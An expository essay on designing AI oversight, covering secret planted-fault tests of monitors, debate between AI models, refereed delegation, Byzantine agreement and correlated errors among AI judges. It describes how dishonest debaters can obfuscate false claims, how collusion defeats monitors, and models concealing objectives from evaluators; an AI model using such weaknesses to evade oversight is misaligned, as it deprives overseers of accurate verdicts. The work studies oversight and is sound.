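That "if" matters because three guards who watch one another can also agree to split the treasure. Hurwicz notes elsewhere in the lecture that a normally law-abiding person may no longer gain by keeping the rules when everyone else breaks them. So overseers who watch one another may settle into either honesty or shared corruption, and the arrangement alone does not determine which.

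### Rahman's secret tests

Even a monitor who takes no bribes may not bother to look. The economist David Rahman proposed a remedy in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012). His 2010 working version begins with Ann, who owns a restaurant and hires Bob to check each night whether the money in the till matches the bills. If she pays him extra for reporting a mismatch, he will report one without counting. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie but no reason to count either.

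In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob can't tell which kind of night it is unless he counts.

Suppose that counting costs Bob effort worth $10 and that Ann takes money on one night in five, at random. She pays him $15 for correctly reporting a match and $60 for correctly reporting a mismatch. If he counts and reports truthfully, he can expect 0.8 × $15 + 0.2 × $60 = $24, which leaves $14 after his effort. If he doesn't count and gives the same report every night, he can expect $12, whether he reports a match or a mismatch. So he does better by counting and telling the truth.

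Real organisations use similar tests. Rahman cites American airport security managers, who superimpose images of bombs on inspectors' screens, and police departments, which drop wallets of marked money near patrol officers to see whether they hand them in. An AI regulator could likewise test an evaluator by secretly training a model to misbehave in a known way and sending it to the evaluator.

The restaurant contract would need a change first, because Bob loses his pay if he reports a waiter's theft from the till on a night when Ann takes nothing. Rahman's formal model avoids this problem because the worker, in equilibrium, does exactly what the owner secretly asks, so the monitor finds only planted faults. AI models, however, have many faults that nobody planted. A regulator would do better to follow another of Rahman's examples. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small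 tasks, batches of images to be judged occasionally include some whose quality is already known. The regulator could similarly include known cases, grade the evaluator on those alone, and investigate every other fault the evaluator reports.

Rahman grants that collusion can defeat his contracts. If Ann's accomplice tells Bob which nights are tests, Bob can stop counting. Someone must also watch Ann, unless she has no reason to cheat. In a version with two workers, Rahman sets payments among the workers and the monitor that always sum to zero. The owner then neither gains nor loses by any report, and "nobody needs to monitor the principal". The regress ends at a person with no stake in the answer, as the Roman maxim requires of a judge. Few real regulators fit that description exactly, because they have budgets and reputations to protect.

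### The argument for structural separation

In *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, Sawaf (2026) applies the case against self-judgement to AI companies. He argues that whatever judges an AI system must be structurally separate from both the system and its operator, and that a company cannot make up for a lack of separation by improving its internal safety work.

The first argument concerns the meaning of "governing". Sawaf argues that governing is like refereeing, and that a football team officiating its own match is not refereeing. This proves less than it seems to, because golfers call penalties on themselves, and their calls are still judgements even if we doubt some of them. Even if we accept Sawaf's definition, a company can rename its safety work "internal risk management", and we still have to find out how much harm that work prevents.

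Sawaf then gives five precedents: courts, financial audit, bank supervision, drug approval and professional licensing. In each, he argues, society learned through painful experience to have outsiders do the judging. The precedents are good evidence that outside checks are often worth having, but Sawaf chose fields that support his case, and Vermeule's examples from public law count against it. Licensing is also a mixed example, since practising doctors often sit on the boards that license doctors. And a single outside drug regulator can satisfy his principle.

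His strongest premise is that an AI system that evaluates itself may drift, and its evaluations will drift with it, so the two fail together "by construction". Sawaf concedes that self-evaluation can be reliable when the evaluator's failures are independent of the system's. The degree of independence varies with the arrangement and has to be measured. A model grading its own answers is likely to have the same blind spots it had when it wrote them. A separately trained filter may share fewer of them, even if it runs on the same computers, and human safety staff do not drift when the model does. An outside firm that uses the developer's model to grade answers will make many of the same errors, even though it has separate owners.

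Safety staff have a different weakness, a lack of power to stop plans they object to. Sawaf illustrates this with a press report that OpenAI went ahead with its plan to allow adult content after staff raised the alarm. Better detection would have changed nothing, because staff had already seen the problem. An outside body would help only if it had the power to stop the plan.

Sawaf proposes a "judgment layer" between an AI system and its users. It would inspect every request and response, and it would be accountable to someone other than the operator. He requires any framework to cover the whole range of threats and gives no credit for partial success, yet his layer excludes models that people run on their own machines. He also leaves open which organisations should run it. He argues for an external judge but gives no reason to have several.

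### How many checkers this requires

Suppose a country has one AI regulator and a national audit office that examines only the regulator. The audit office has its own budget and appoints its own staff. It plants faulty models among those the regulator tests and publishes the regulator's score. Neither the developers nor the regulator certify themselves. If the audit office must also answer to someone, it can answer to voters or a legislature.

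This arrangement meets the only requirement that the case against self-certification can justify, which is that an outsider with no stake in the verdict can check the overseer and report what they find. Yet only one body checks the developers, so the oversight is not plural. The methods don't need to be diverse either, because the audit office already knows which faults it planted. Spivack infers a need for diverse external evaluators directly from the limits of self-certification, but that step requires a separate argument about what the regulator's own tests would miss.

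## Formal results in which the number of parties matters

Computer scientists and economists have proved several results in which a second, third or fourth party changes what a group can achieve. These results rely on assumptions about who may lie, who can talk to whom and who makes the decision, not on undecidability.

### One expert and a judge who asks at random

Suppose a judge with an ordinary computer wants an answer from an expert who has unlimited computing power but may lie. Complexity theorists call the judge a verifier and the expert a prover. Their exchange is an interactive proof if an honest prover can almost always convince the verifier of a true claim, and no prover has more than a small chance of convincing the verifier of a false one. These two conditions are probabilistic versions of completeness and soundness.

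*MIP\*=RE* (Ji, Natarajan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two networks of points joined by lines. The prover claims that the networks differ in structure, meaning that no relabelling of the points would turn one into the other. Nobody knows how to write a short proof of this for every such pair, so the verifier tests the prover instead. The verifier secretly picks one of the networks by tossing a coin, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which network it was. If the structures differ, the prover can always tell. If they are the same, the shuffled copy could equally well have come from either network, so even a prover with unlimited computing power can only guess, and has a 50% chance of being caught. The probability that a lying prover passes twenty rounds is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

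By about 1990, researchers had shown that the claims a single prover can prove in this way are exactly those in the class PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows only as a polynomial in the size of the problem. An example is working out which player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves.

### Two experts in separate rooms

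Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols* that the class becomes NEXP when there are two provers who cannot communicate. In NEXP, a "yes" answer always has a written proof that a computer could check, but the proof may be exponentially long. For a problem stated in 100 symbols, it might be 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) symbols long, which no judge could read.

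Another example from Ji and colleagues, retold here with people in place of points, shows why separate questioning exposes lies. In a large group, everyone has the same number of rivals. Two provers claim to know how to split the group into a red team and a blue team so that at least 90% of rival pairs are on opposite teams. The verifier knows that either such a split exists or no split separates more than 60% of the pairs. The verifier picks a pair of rivals at random, say Ana and Ben. Each prover, alone in a room, hears one of the two names, chosen at random, and must name that person's team. Half the time both provers hear the same name, and their answers must match. Otherwise, their answers must differ.

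If the split exists, the provers can pass at least 95% of the time by following it, but if it doesn't, they will pass at most 90% of the time. A prover who hears "Ana" cannot know whether the other has heard "Ana" or "Ben", so neither can do better than settling on an answer for every person in advance, and a full list of answers is itself a split. A single prover who heard both questions could pass every time without knowing any split, by giving matching answers when the two names were the same and different answers when they weren't.

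Repetition makes the small gap between 95% and 90% decisive. If the verifier plays 1,000 rounds and accepts a claim only when at least 925 pass, it accepts a false one less than 1% of the time.

In this example the provers could have written out the teams for the verifier to count, but the method is needed when the full list is too long to write down. The verifier then treats the proof as a huge book. It asks one prover what the book says in, for example, 100 places, then asks the other prover about one of those places, chosen at random. A lone prover could invent each answer to suit the questions so far. With two provers, any answer that differs from the other prover's version of the book has at least a 1% chance of being checked, so the chance of giving such an answer in each of 1,000 rounds without being caught is at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. Once the answers have to come from a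 fixed book, the verifier can test the book itself for errors, and Babai and colleagues devoted much of their work to designing that test.

They describe the gain from the second prover as "apparently huge". They say "apparently" because nobody has proved that NEXP is larger than PSPACE, although it contains every problem in PSPACE and most theorists believe it is larger. Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Kilian and Wigderson, who introduced the model in 1988, showed that two provers can establish anything that a larger number can.

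The provers also need much less independence from each other than overseers should have. They may have the same employer, want the same verdict and agree on a strategy beforehand, as long as they cannot communicate during the questioning. A regulator could therefore meet this requirement by questioning two copies of one AI model on isolated computers.

The main result of Ji and colleagues is that provers who share entangled quantum particles can convince a verifier that a program will stop, however long the program takes. This does not solve the halting problem, because no such method can confirm every case in which a program runs forever.

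### Debate between AI models

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed replacing the provers with AI models, an idea they called AI safety via debate. Two models argue for opposing answers, a human judge decides which argued better, and training rewards the winner. Proponents hope that lying will be harder than exposing a lie, which would make honesty the winning strategy. Theorists are still developing the idea in papers such as *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026).

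In principle, a judge can settle the same questions with two ideal opposing debaters as with a single all-powerful prover. Both setups reach PSPACE, which consists of exactly those questions that a game between two opposing players can decide. The second debater does reduce the judge's work. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) considers debaters with realistic limits on their computing time, who work on problems that need many human judgements. Under suitable assumptions, the number of judgements the human has to make stays constant, however long the reasoning becomes. If an argument has 10,000 steps, the opponent can point to the one they dispute and the judge can examine that one.

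This works only if a careful person with enough time could check all 10,000 steps, so debate can save the judge time but can't produce a judgement that no human could make.

The opponent must also be able to find the bad step. A dishonest debater may divide a false claim into so many tangled parts that the opponent knows there is an error but cannot locate it. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) propose that one model, the prover, break the claim into parts while the other, the estimator, estimates how likely each part is to be true. They prove that an honest estimator wins on average against such tangles, using about as much computation as the dishonest side. An honest prover can always win with a stable argument, which roughly means one whose conclusion survives small errors in the estimates. The protocol rejects unstable arguments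 even when they are true, so a developer with a safe model could lose the debate about whether the model is safe.

Debate does not need a second organisation, because both debaters can be copies of one model running on one company's computers. But if the copies share a blind spot, neither will point it out.

### Two servers and a million steps

Suppose a judge pays two firms to run the same program for a million steps, and they report different results. Running it again would settle the matter, but the judge hired the firms because running it takes too much computation. Canetti and colleagues devised a method that settles the dispute with much less computation, and *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) sets it out in detail. It belongs to a family of methods called refereed delegation.

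Each server can supply a fingerprint of the computer's entire memory after any step. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code calculated from the data, and nobody can feasibly find two different sets of data with the same code. The servers agree about the starting point and disagree about the end. The judge asks both for the fingerprint after step 500,000. If the fingerprints match, the judge searches the second half of the run, and if they differ, the first half. The judge then repeats the process on that half. Each round halves the disputed stretch, so twenty rounds reduce a million steps to one, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576.

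The servers now agree about the memory before that step but disagree about the memory after it. For example, the step might add 17 and 25, and one server might have recorded 43. The judge carries out this single step, using only the small part of the memory the step needs, and sees which server is wrong.

*Dave* (2024), a later version of the method, states explicitly that an honest server cannot lose at this point. But a server can also lose by not replying in time, so an attacker who can cut the honest server off from the judge can still win.

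The judge needs only one honest server, however many are dishonest, because it can test competing results against each other until one remains. As with the bribed evaluators, if up to *f* servers may be dishonest, the judge needs *f* + 1. If all the servers give the same false answer, the judge sees no dispute and accepts it.

Even so, the second server is not always necessary. *Refereed Learning* (2025) notes that protocols for one untrusted server also exist, but that refereed delegation is simpler and significantly more efficient. For many computations, then, the reason for adding a server is prudential, because it saves money. At least one refereed delegation protocol is in commercial use, where it gives competing providers an incentive to tell the truth.

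*Verde* (2025) applies the method to machine learning. It could help a regulator check whether a developer trained a model with the program and data it declared. Two trainers run the training, and a referee finds the first training step where their records differ, then the first operation within that step where they differ. If the trainers disagree about the operation's input, the honest one can often produce a short proof that its input belongs to a record they both accepted earlier, and the dishonest one cannot.

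Both runs have to be exactly reproducible. Otherwise two honest trainers might get slightly different numbers because their chips round differently, and the referee would rule against one of them. Verde therefore enforces identical execution and controls the random choices in training. For a frontier model, the second trainer would also have to repeat an extremely expensive run, and the result would show only how the developer trained the model, not whether the model is safe.

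### Agreement without a trusted judge

In 1982 Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, asked how the parts of a computer system can act together when some of them send false and conflicting messages. They pictured generals camped around an enemy city, some of them traitors, with only messengers to connect them. Overseers could face the same problem. Suppose that an evaluator tests a model and tells two regulators, A and B, either to block it or to allow it, and that nobody stands above all three. There are two requirements:

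1. If the evaluator is honest, every honest regulator does what the evaluator said.
2. Even if the evaluator is dishonest, all honest regulators do the same thing.

One of the three parties may be dishonest. The regulators can phone each other, but a call leaves no evidence of what anyone else said.

The evaluator tells A to block, but B tells A that the evaluator said "allow". Either B is lying or the evaluator told A and B different things, and A cannot tell which. Because B may be the liar, requirement 1 obliges A to block whenever the evaluator says "block", whatever B reports. By the same reasoning, B must allow the model whenever the evaluator says "allow". An evaluator who says "block" to A and "allow" to B can therefore make two honest regulators do opposite things, which breaks requirement 2. Lamport and colleagues warn readers to distrust informal arguments like this one, because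 mistakes are easy to make in them, and refer readers to a rigorous proof of the same result.

A third regulator, C, solves the problem. Each regulator tells the other two what it heard, then follows the majority of its three reports. If an honest evaluator says "block" and C lies about it, A still has "block" from both the evaluator and B. If the evaluator is the liar, all three regulators are honest, so they end up with the same three reports and the same majority.

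In general, coping with *f* dishonest parties takes at least 3*f* + 1 parties in all: four for one dishonest party, seven for two and ten for three. If 3*f* parties were enough, three people could each control *f* of them. A single dishonest person would then corrupt only *f* parties, so three people could cope with one dishonest person among them, which is impossible.

The same device shows how to count overseers. If one ministry controls four of ten regulators, a corrupt ministry produces four faults, but ten parties can withstand only three.

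Fewer parties are needed if nobody can forge a signed message. B can no longer misquote the evaluator, and an evaluator who has signed both "block" and "allow" is exposed as soon as A and B exchange documents. A and B can then apply a rule agreed beforehand, such as blocking the model whenever the orders conflict, so three parties can cope with one traitor. The method works for any number of traitors, *f*, but agreement only means something if at least two honest parties remain, so the useful minimum is *f* + 2 parties. Regulators can easily sign and publish their documents, so the larger minimum required without signatures will seldom apply to them.

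The method also assumes that messages arrive, and that recipients know who sent them and notice when one is missing. Even then, it ensures only that the regulators agree, not that they are right. If the evaluator makes an honest mistake, every regulator will adopt it.

Having each regulator test the model and then vote would help with that, but dishonest regulators could still decide a close vote. Lamport and colleagues accept this because, if loyal generals are almost equally divided, "neither decision could be called bad". That may be fair for a choice between attack and retreat, but it is much less comforting for AI. If seven honest regulators split four to three in favour of blocking a model that really is dangerous, three dishonest ones can get it released by six votes to four.

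The parties in this theorem need not be organisations. One of the original applications was a missile defence system with several computing sites, all presumably belonging to one country's armed forces. The theorem requires parties that fail separately, and these need to be separate organisations only if a whole organisation might be the traitor.

### Two biased advisers

A second party can also help when a decision-maker relies on advice. Economists call advice "cheap talk" when the adviser gives up nothing by offering it and the listener cannot check it. A single adviser whose aims differ from the decision-maker's will usually shade the truth, and Crawford and Sobel showed in 1982 that such an adviser never reveals everything when the decision is about a single quantity. But Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proved that two biased advisers usually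 can reveal everything if the decision has more than one dimension, however large their biases.

Suppose a regulator has to decide how many months of testing a model needs and how many millions of dollars the developer should spend on security. The developer and a security contractor both know the right figures. The developer wants three months less testing than the right figure, but agrees with the right figure for security. The contractor wants to sell $3 million more security than the right figure, but has no stake in the testing. If the regulator asks the developer about both matters, the developer will understate the testing needed. The regulator should instead ask the developer about security and the contractor about testing. Each answer then affects only a matter on which the adviser's interests don't conflict with the regulator's, so neither adviser gains by lying.

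Real advisers are seldom biased about only one quantity. The developer might want less testing and also somewhat less security. If the regulator knows the biases, it can ask each adviser about a combination of the two quantities that lies at right angles to that adviser's bias. This works unless both biases lie along the same line. If both advisers care only about the length of testing, for instance, the regulator has no disinterested adviser to ask about it.

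The advisers cannot defeat the scheme by making a deal, because each would gain by breaking it. Each adviser's loss is the sum of the squared gaps between what they want and what they get on each matter. If both are honest, each loses 3² = 9. If they agree that the contractor will understate the testing by one month and the developer will overstate the security by $1 million, each loses only 2² + 1² = 5. But if the contractor keeps the bargain, the developer can reduce its loss to 2² = 4 by telling the truth about security. The contractor has the same incentive to tell the truth about testing.

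Battaglini proves in his 1999 working version that no such deal can hold when losses take this squared form, and says that the result can fail for other forms. He considers only deals that nobody can enforce. A contract or a common owner could hold the advisers to a deal.

Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, found a more serious weakness. In their example, a policymaker divides a fixed budget between education, the military and healthcare. One analyst is biased towards education and the other towards the military. Under Battaglini's method, the policymaker asks each analyst about the other's favourite. Suppose the right shares are 30% for education and 40% for the military. If the analyst who favours the military reports 70% for education and the other truthfully reports 40% for the military, the reports add up to 110%. The policymaker can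 see that someone has lied but not who, and any response may reward one of them for lying. Ambrus and Takahashi prove that when the options are limited in this way, and the biases are large and point in sufficiently different directions, the policymaker can't count on getting the whole truth. Regulators work with fixed budgets and staff, so they will often be in this position.

### Who answers and who decides

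These results differ in which parties have to be plural, and in what happens if those parties collude.

| Result | Who must be plural | Fewest parties | Effect of collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive proofs reaching NEXP | Provers | Two | A rehearsed story is harmless, but contact during questioning is fatal |
| Debate | Opposing AI models | Two | The judge loses the critic |
| Refereed delegation | Servers | *f* + 1 | If all collude, the judge accepts a false result |
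| Byzantine agreement | Those who must act together | 3*f* + 1, or *f* + 2 with signatures | Harmless among up to *f* parties |
| Expert advice | Advisers | Two | Unenforceable deals can fail, but binding ones can succeed |

In all of these results except Byzantine agreement, several parties supply answers and one judge decides. The judge may be slow, ignorant or short of money, but the proofs assume that the judge is honest and follows the procedure, so they offer no protection against a judge who has taken a bribe. A single global AI regulator could use all four methods, and would have good reason to, because they let an overseer with modest resources check people who know far more.

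Some of these arrangements would still count as plural oversight. If the two servers belong to separate auditing firms that check a developer's training run, then two bodies oversee the developer, even though the regulator makes the final decision. The regulator needs both firms if it lacks the resources to repeat their work, has no workable protocol for a single firm, and must allow for one firm being dishonest. These conditions are quite plausible, but they are a reason to have several auditors rather than several regulators.

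Byzantine agreement is the only one of these results that doesn't require a trusted judge, so it comes closest to Spivack's conclusion that no single body should have final authority. It would matter if the AI agencies of several countries had to act together on a dangerous model and none would accept another as referee. With signed messages, three agencies could coordinate even if one were dishonest. They would need this procedure only because they had no referee they all trusted, and no theorem rules out such a referee.

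## How shared errors limit what extra overseers add

In most of the formal results above, a party either follows the procedure or cheats. But honest overseers also make mistakes, which Spivack's theorem about diverse coverage leaves out. A second overseer adds less the more its mistakes overlap with those of the first.

### When two overseers miss the same case

Suppose two evaluators each miss 10% of dangerous models, and a warning from either stops a release. If their errors are independent, the second evaluator misses 10% of the models that the first one missed, so together they miss 1% of dangerous models.

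In practice errors tend to overlap. The correlation coefficient, *r*, is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when both evaluators miss exactly the same models. If each misses a share *p*, the share that both miss is

*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*).

The term *p*² is the probability that both evaluators miss a dangerous model if their errors are independent, and the rest is the increase from shared errors. With *p* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.4, the total probability is 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.046, or 4.6%. Out of 1,000 dangerous models, one evaluator misses 100, two with independent errors both miss 10, and two with a correlation of 0.4 both miss 46. The second evaluator is still well worth having, but assuming independence would understate the number of missed models by a factor of almost five.

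The assumption that overseers err independently is hard to check when failures are rare. If two overseers each miss one case in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both will miss the same case about once in a million, and confirming this would take millions of cases with known answers. For this reason, Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence in software that lives depend on.

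### Effective votes

Now suppose that *n* overseers each score a model and we average their scores. Independent errors partly cancel, so the variance of the average (a measure of its typical squared error) is one *n*th of the variance of a single score. If every pair of errors has correlation *r*, the variance falls only by a factor of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

This is the effective number of votes, a measure from Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling. It is the number of independent overseers whose average would be equally precise.

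| Overseers | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| No limit | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |

If the errors of any two overseers have correlation *r*, then however many overseers we add, they are never equivalent to more than 1/*r* independent ones. At a correlation of 0.4, a hundred overseers are equivalent to fewer than two and a half independent ones.

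The ceiling applies to averages and does not determine how often all overseers fail at once. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) cites a result that correlations between pairs do not determine this either. If three evaluators each miss 100 of 1,000 dangerous models, with a correlation of 0.4 between each pair, then any two jointly miss 46. With these same correlations, the third evaluator could miss all 46 models that the other two both miss, or it could catch all of them, leaving none that all three miss.

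### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet gave the classic argument for large panels. If each voter is more likely than not to be right about a yes-or-no question, and the voters err independently, then the majority vote of an odd-sized panel becomes more accurate as the panel grows, and approaches certainty. If each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time with three voters and 90% with nine. If each voter is instead more likely to be wrong than right, larger panels are less accurate.

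Shared errors can remove the guarantee that a large enough panel will almost always be right. If every voter gets the same 10% of questions wrong, for instance, no panel can be right more than 90% of the time, however large it is.

A panel whose members make correlated errors can be less accurate than each member alone. Suppose three regulators all judge correctly in 55% of cases, and in the other 45% exactly two of them are wrong, with each pair equally likely. Each regulator is then right in 70% of cases, but the majority is right in only 55%. The correlation between their errors is about 0.29, so the formula gives the panel 1.9 effective votes, even though the public would be better served by relying on any one regulator.

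### Programs written in isolation

In N-version programming, software engineers tried to make errors independent by having several teams work separately on programs for the same specification. All the programs run at once, and the system uses the majority output. Engineers expected very high reliability because they assumed that separately written programs would fail independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) directly tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 test cases, so that a shared set would not filter out common faults. Knight and Leveson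 then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But on some inputs eight programs failed together, which would almost never happen if failures were independent. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. The students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest.

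Knight and Leveson let the students use any reference books they liked, because two separate organisations might well consult the same sources.

Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that they had examined one hypothesis, the statistical independence of failures, and had not shown that extra versions were useless. Salako and Strigini (2013) point out in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?* that pairs of programs in the experiment failed together far more often than independence predicts, but still far less often than the average single program failed.

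In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. They used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entry test. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if programs failed independently. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake of using the circle through three points where the specification called for the smallest circle containing them.

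Ron and colleagues also formed every possible trio of programs and let the majority decide. The average number of failures fell from 387 per program to 131 per trio. Much of that gain came from outvoting one program that failed on 10,469 inputs and accounted for more than half of all failures. When two programs in a trio shared a fault, they outvoted the third, and the worst trios still failed on 419 inputs.

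### Why isolation is not enough

People who never communicate can still make correlated errors, because some cases are harder than others. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee modelled this in 1985. Suppose that 80% of dangerous models are easy to recognise and any evaluator misses 2.5% of them, while the other 20% are hard and any evaluator misses 40%. Each evaluator then misses 10% overall. Two evaluators working in isolation would both miss 0.025² of the easy models and 0.4² of the hard ones, which comes to 3.25% of the total, rather than the 1% (0.1²) expected if their errors were uncorrelated. The overlap grows as difficulty varies more, as *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* also notes.

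This calculation assumes that both evaluators find the same models hard. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller (1989) showed that having teams deliberately use different methods lowers the probability of joint failure and could, in theory, lower it below what it would be if the teams failed independently.

For example, suppose that half of all dangerous models help users make weapons and half conceal an objective. One evaluator attacks models with hostile prompts, and misses 2% of the weapons cases but 18% of the hidden objectives. Another studies internal computations and has these rates reversed. Each misses 10% overall. Within either group, they both miss only 0.02 × 0.18, or 0.36%, which is about a third of the 1% that independent errors would give, so *r* in the formula is slightly negative.

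Using different methods does not guarantee such a result. The methods must also have different weaknesses, and an evaluator may not know where its own method is weak.

Evaluators who work in isolation also cannot correct one another's mistakes. Salako and Strigini argue that some communication between teams may improve the combined system even if it makes their errors more alike. Suppose that two isolated evaluators each miss 10% of dangerous models and their errors have a correlation of 0.1, so 1.9% of dangerous models get past both. If sharing findings lowers each evaluator's miss rate to 5% but raises the correlation to 0.3, about 1.7% get past both, which is slightly safer for the public.

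### Two lines of safety evidence

The same reasoning applies to evidence. Engineers sometimes support a safety claim with two separate arguments, or legs, one based on testing and the other on analysis of the design. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood) examines how much confidence the extra argument should add. *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) studies the question with a probability model of an idealised case.

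How much a second argument for safety adds depends on what it has in common with the first. Suppose an evaluator has two arguments that a model will not help anyone grow a dangerous virus, one based on the model's answers to test questions and the other on the model's internal activity. Each argument has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, there is a 1% chance that both are wrong. But both arguments may rely on the same list of dangerous requests. If there is a 5% chance that the list omits something important, then the chance that both are wrong is at least 5%, however good the rest of the work is.

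Extra arguments may still be valuable for AI, where a single chain of reasoning is often fragile. If a conclusion needs ten independent claims and each is 95% certain, the chance that all ten hold is only about 60%. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines such an argument about the misuse of models for cyberattacks. According to the paper, it is doubtful that anyone could establish even the individual claims with high confidence, and several diverse arguments for the same conclusion might do better.

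### Errors that AI models share

Most of the recent measurements concern AI judges, which are language models that grade other models' output. Evaluators use them because people cannot read millions of answers. If judges from rival companies made independent errors, a cheap panel of them would be very reliable.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In another dataset, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even when they came from different companies.

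Part of that pattern could come from faulty answer keys. If the key is wrong, two good models that both give the true answer will count as making the same error.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, using a measure that adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. In a separate experiment, nine AI judges marked the answers of 39 models. Every judge gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to its own, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for those models' accuracy. So a developer cannot remove the bias simply by choosing a judge from another company.

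Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied Kish's formula to nine judges from seven model families. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the judges had to decide whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.18 effective votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

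*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) enlarged the panel to 32 judges on the same kind of task and still found only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes. But replacing at most two members of a panel could raise both its accuracy and another measure of its effective size, so the choice of judges mattered more than their number.

The evidence is less clear on which differences between judges reduce the overlap. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product labels, the error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Kohli found a much smaller gap, and the three most correlated pairs all joined judges from different companies. The SynthAVE panel had only about 2.6 effective votes but outperformed each of its members. Kohli's panel did no better than its best member, though an evaluator who lacks the right answers may not know which member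 that is.

In September 2026, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim's *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested newer AI judges on picking the better of two responses. Ten judges, built from five small models that anyone can download, were worth about 3.5 independent votes. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were much more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent, and the three were worth 1.4 independent votes.

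Hossain and colleagues warn that a panel's effective number of votes does not predict how accurate its majority vote will be. In their results, a mixed panel of eleven large and small models had 3.8 effective votes and was right 91.5% of the time, while the three leading models had 1.4 effective votes and were right 93.3% of the time. Adding judges who are often wrong can make a panel more diverse but less accurate.

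A panel cannot discover its shared errors by examining its own votes. If every judge scores flattering answers two points too high, the scores are the same as they would be if those answers really were two points better. Afrin and Shihab prove that, in general, neither the scores nor the disagreement among judges can reveal such a shared error without outside evidence or further assumptions. They also show that selection makes the problem worse, because a developer who produces many candidate answers and keeps the panel's favorite will tend to keep one that the panel overrates. Cases with known answers, like the planted faults in Rahman's contracts, can supply the outside evidence.

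### Do human institutions share errors too?

People seem to share errors as well, though perhaps to a smaller degree. On the same kind of questions, Kohli estimated that ten human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes. But the comparison favours people, because Kohli treated the majority human answer as correct, even if most people had misread the sentence.

There appears to be no comparable figure for the organisations that evaluate AI, so *r* is a guess in the case that matters most. Besides a shared benchmark, shared training and funding could raise it. Staff who trained at the same few companies may find the same failures hard to imagine, as Knight and Leveson's students made mistakes on the same parts of the problem. A funder who worries mainly about biological weapons may pay five organisations to test for that risk and none to test for manipulation.

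Separate organisations that use the same AI tools could make the same errors, even when their staff have nothing in common. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, compared AI judges from four model families and found that each favoured answers from its own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. If several auditors use the same model to grade their test results, their grades will all share its biases. Their reports may then agree closely, and a regulator could easily mistake that agreement for independent confirmation.

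### The ten auditors again

The ten auditors share one test suite, so their errors have a correlation of 1 for any fault the suite cannot detect. The formula then gives 10 / (1 + 9), or one effective vote.

Auditors who share a test suite may still make independent mistakes in running the tests. Suppose the suite has no test that would expose 80 of 1,000 dangerous models, and each auditor misses 2% of the rest through carelessness. One auditor misses about 98 models. With ten auditors, someone almost always catches the models that another missed through carelessness, but all ten still miss the same 80.

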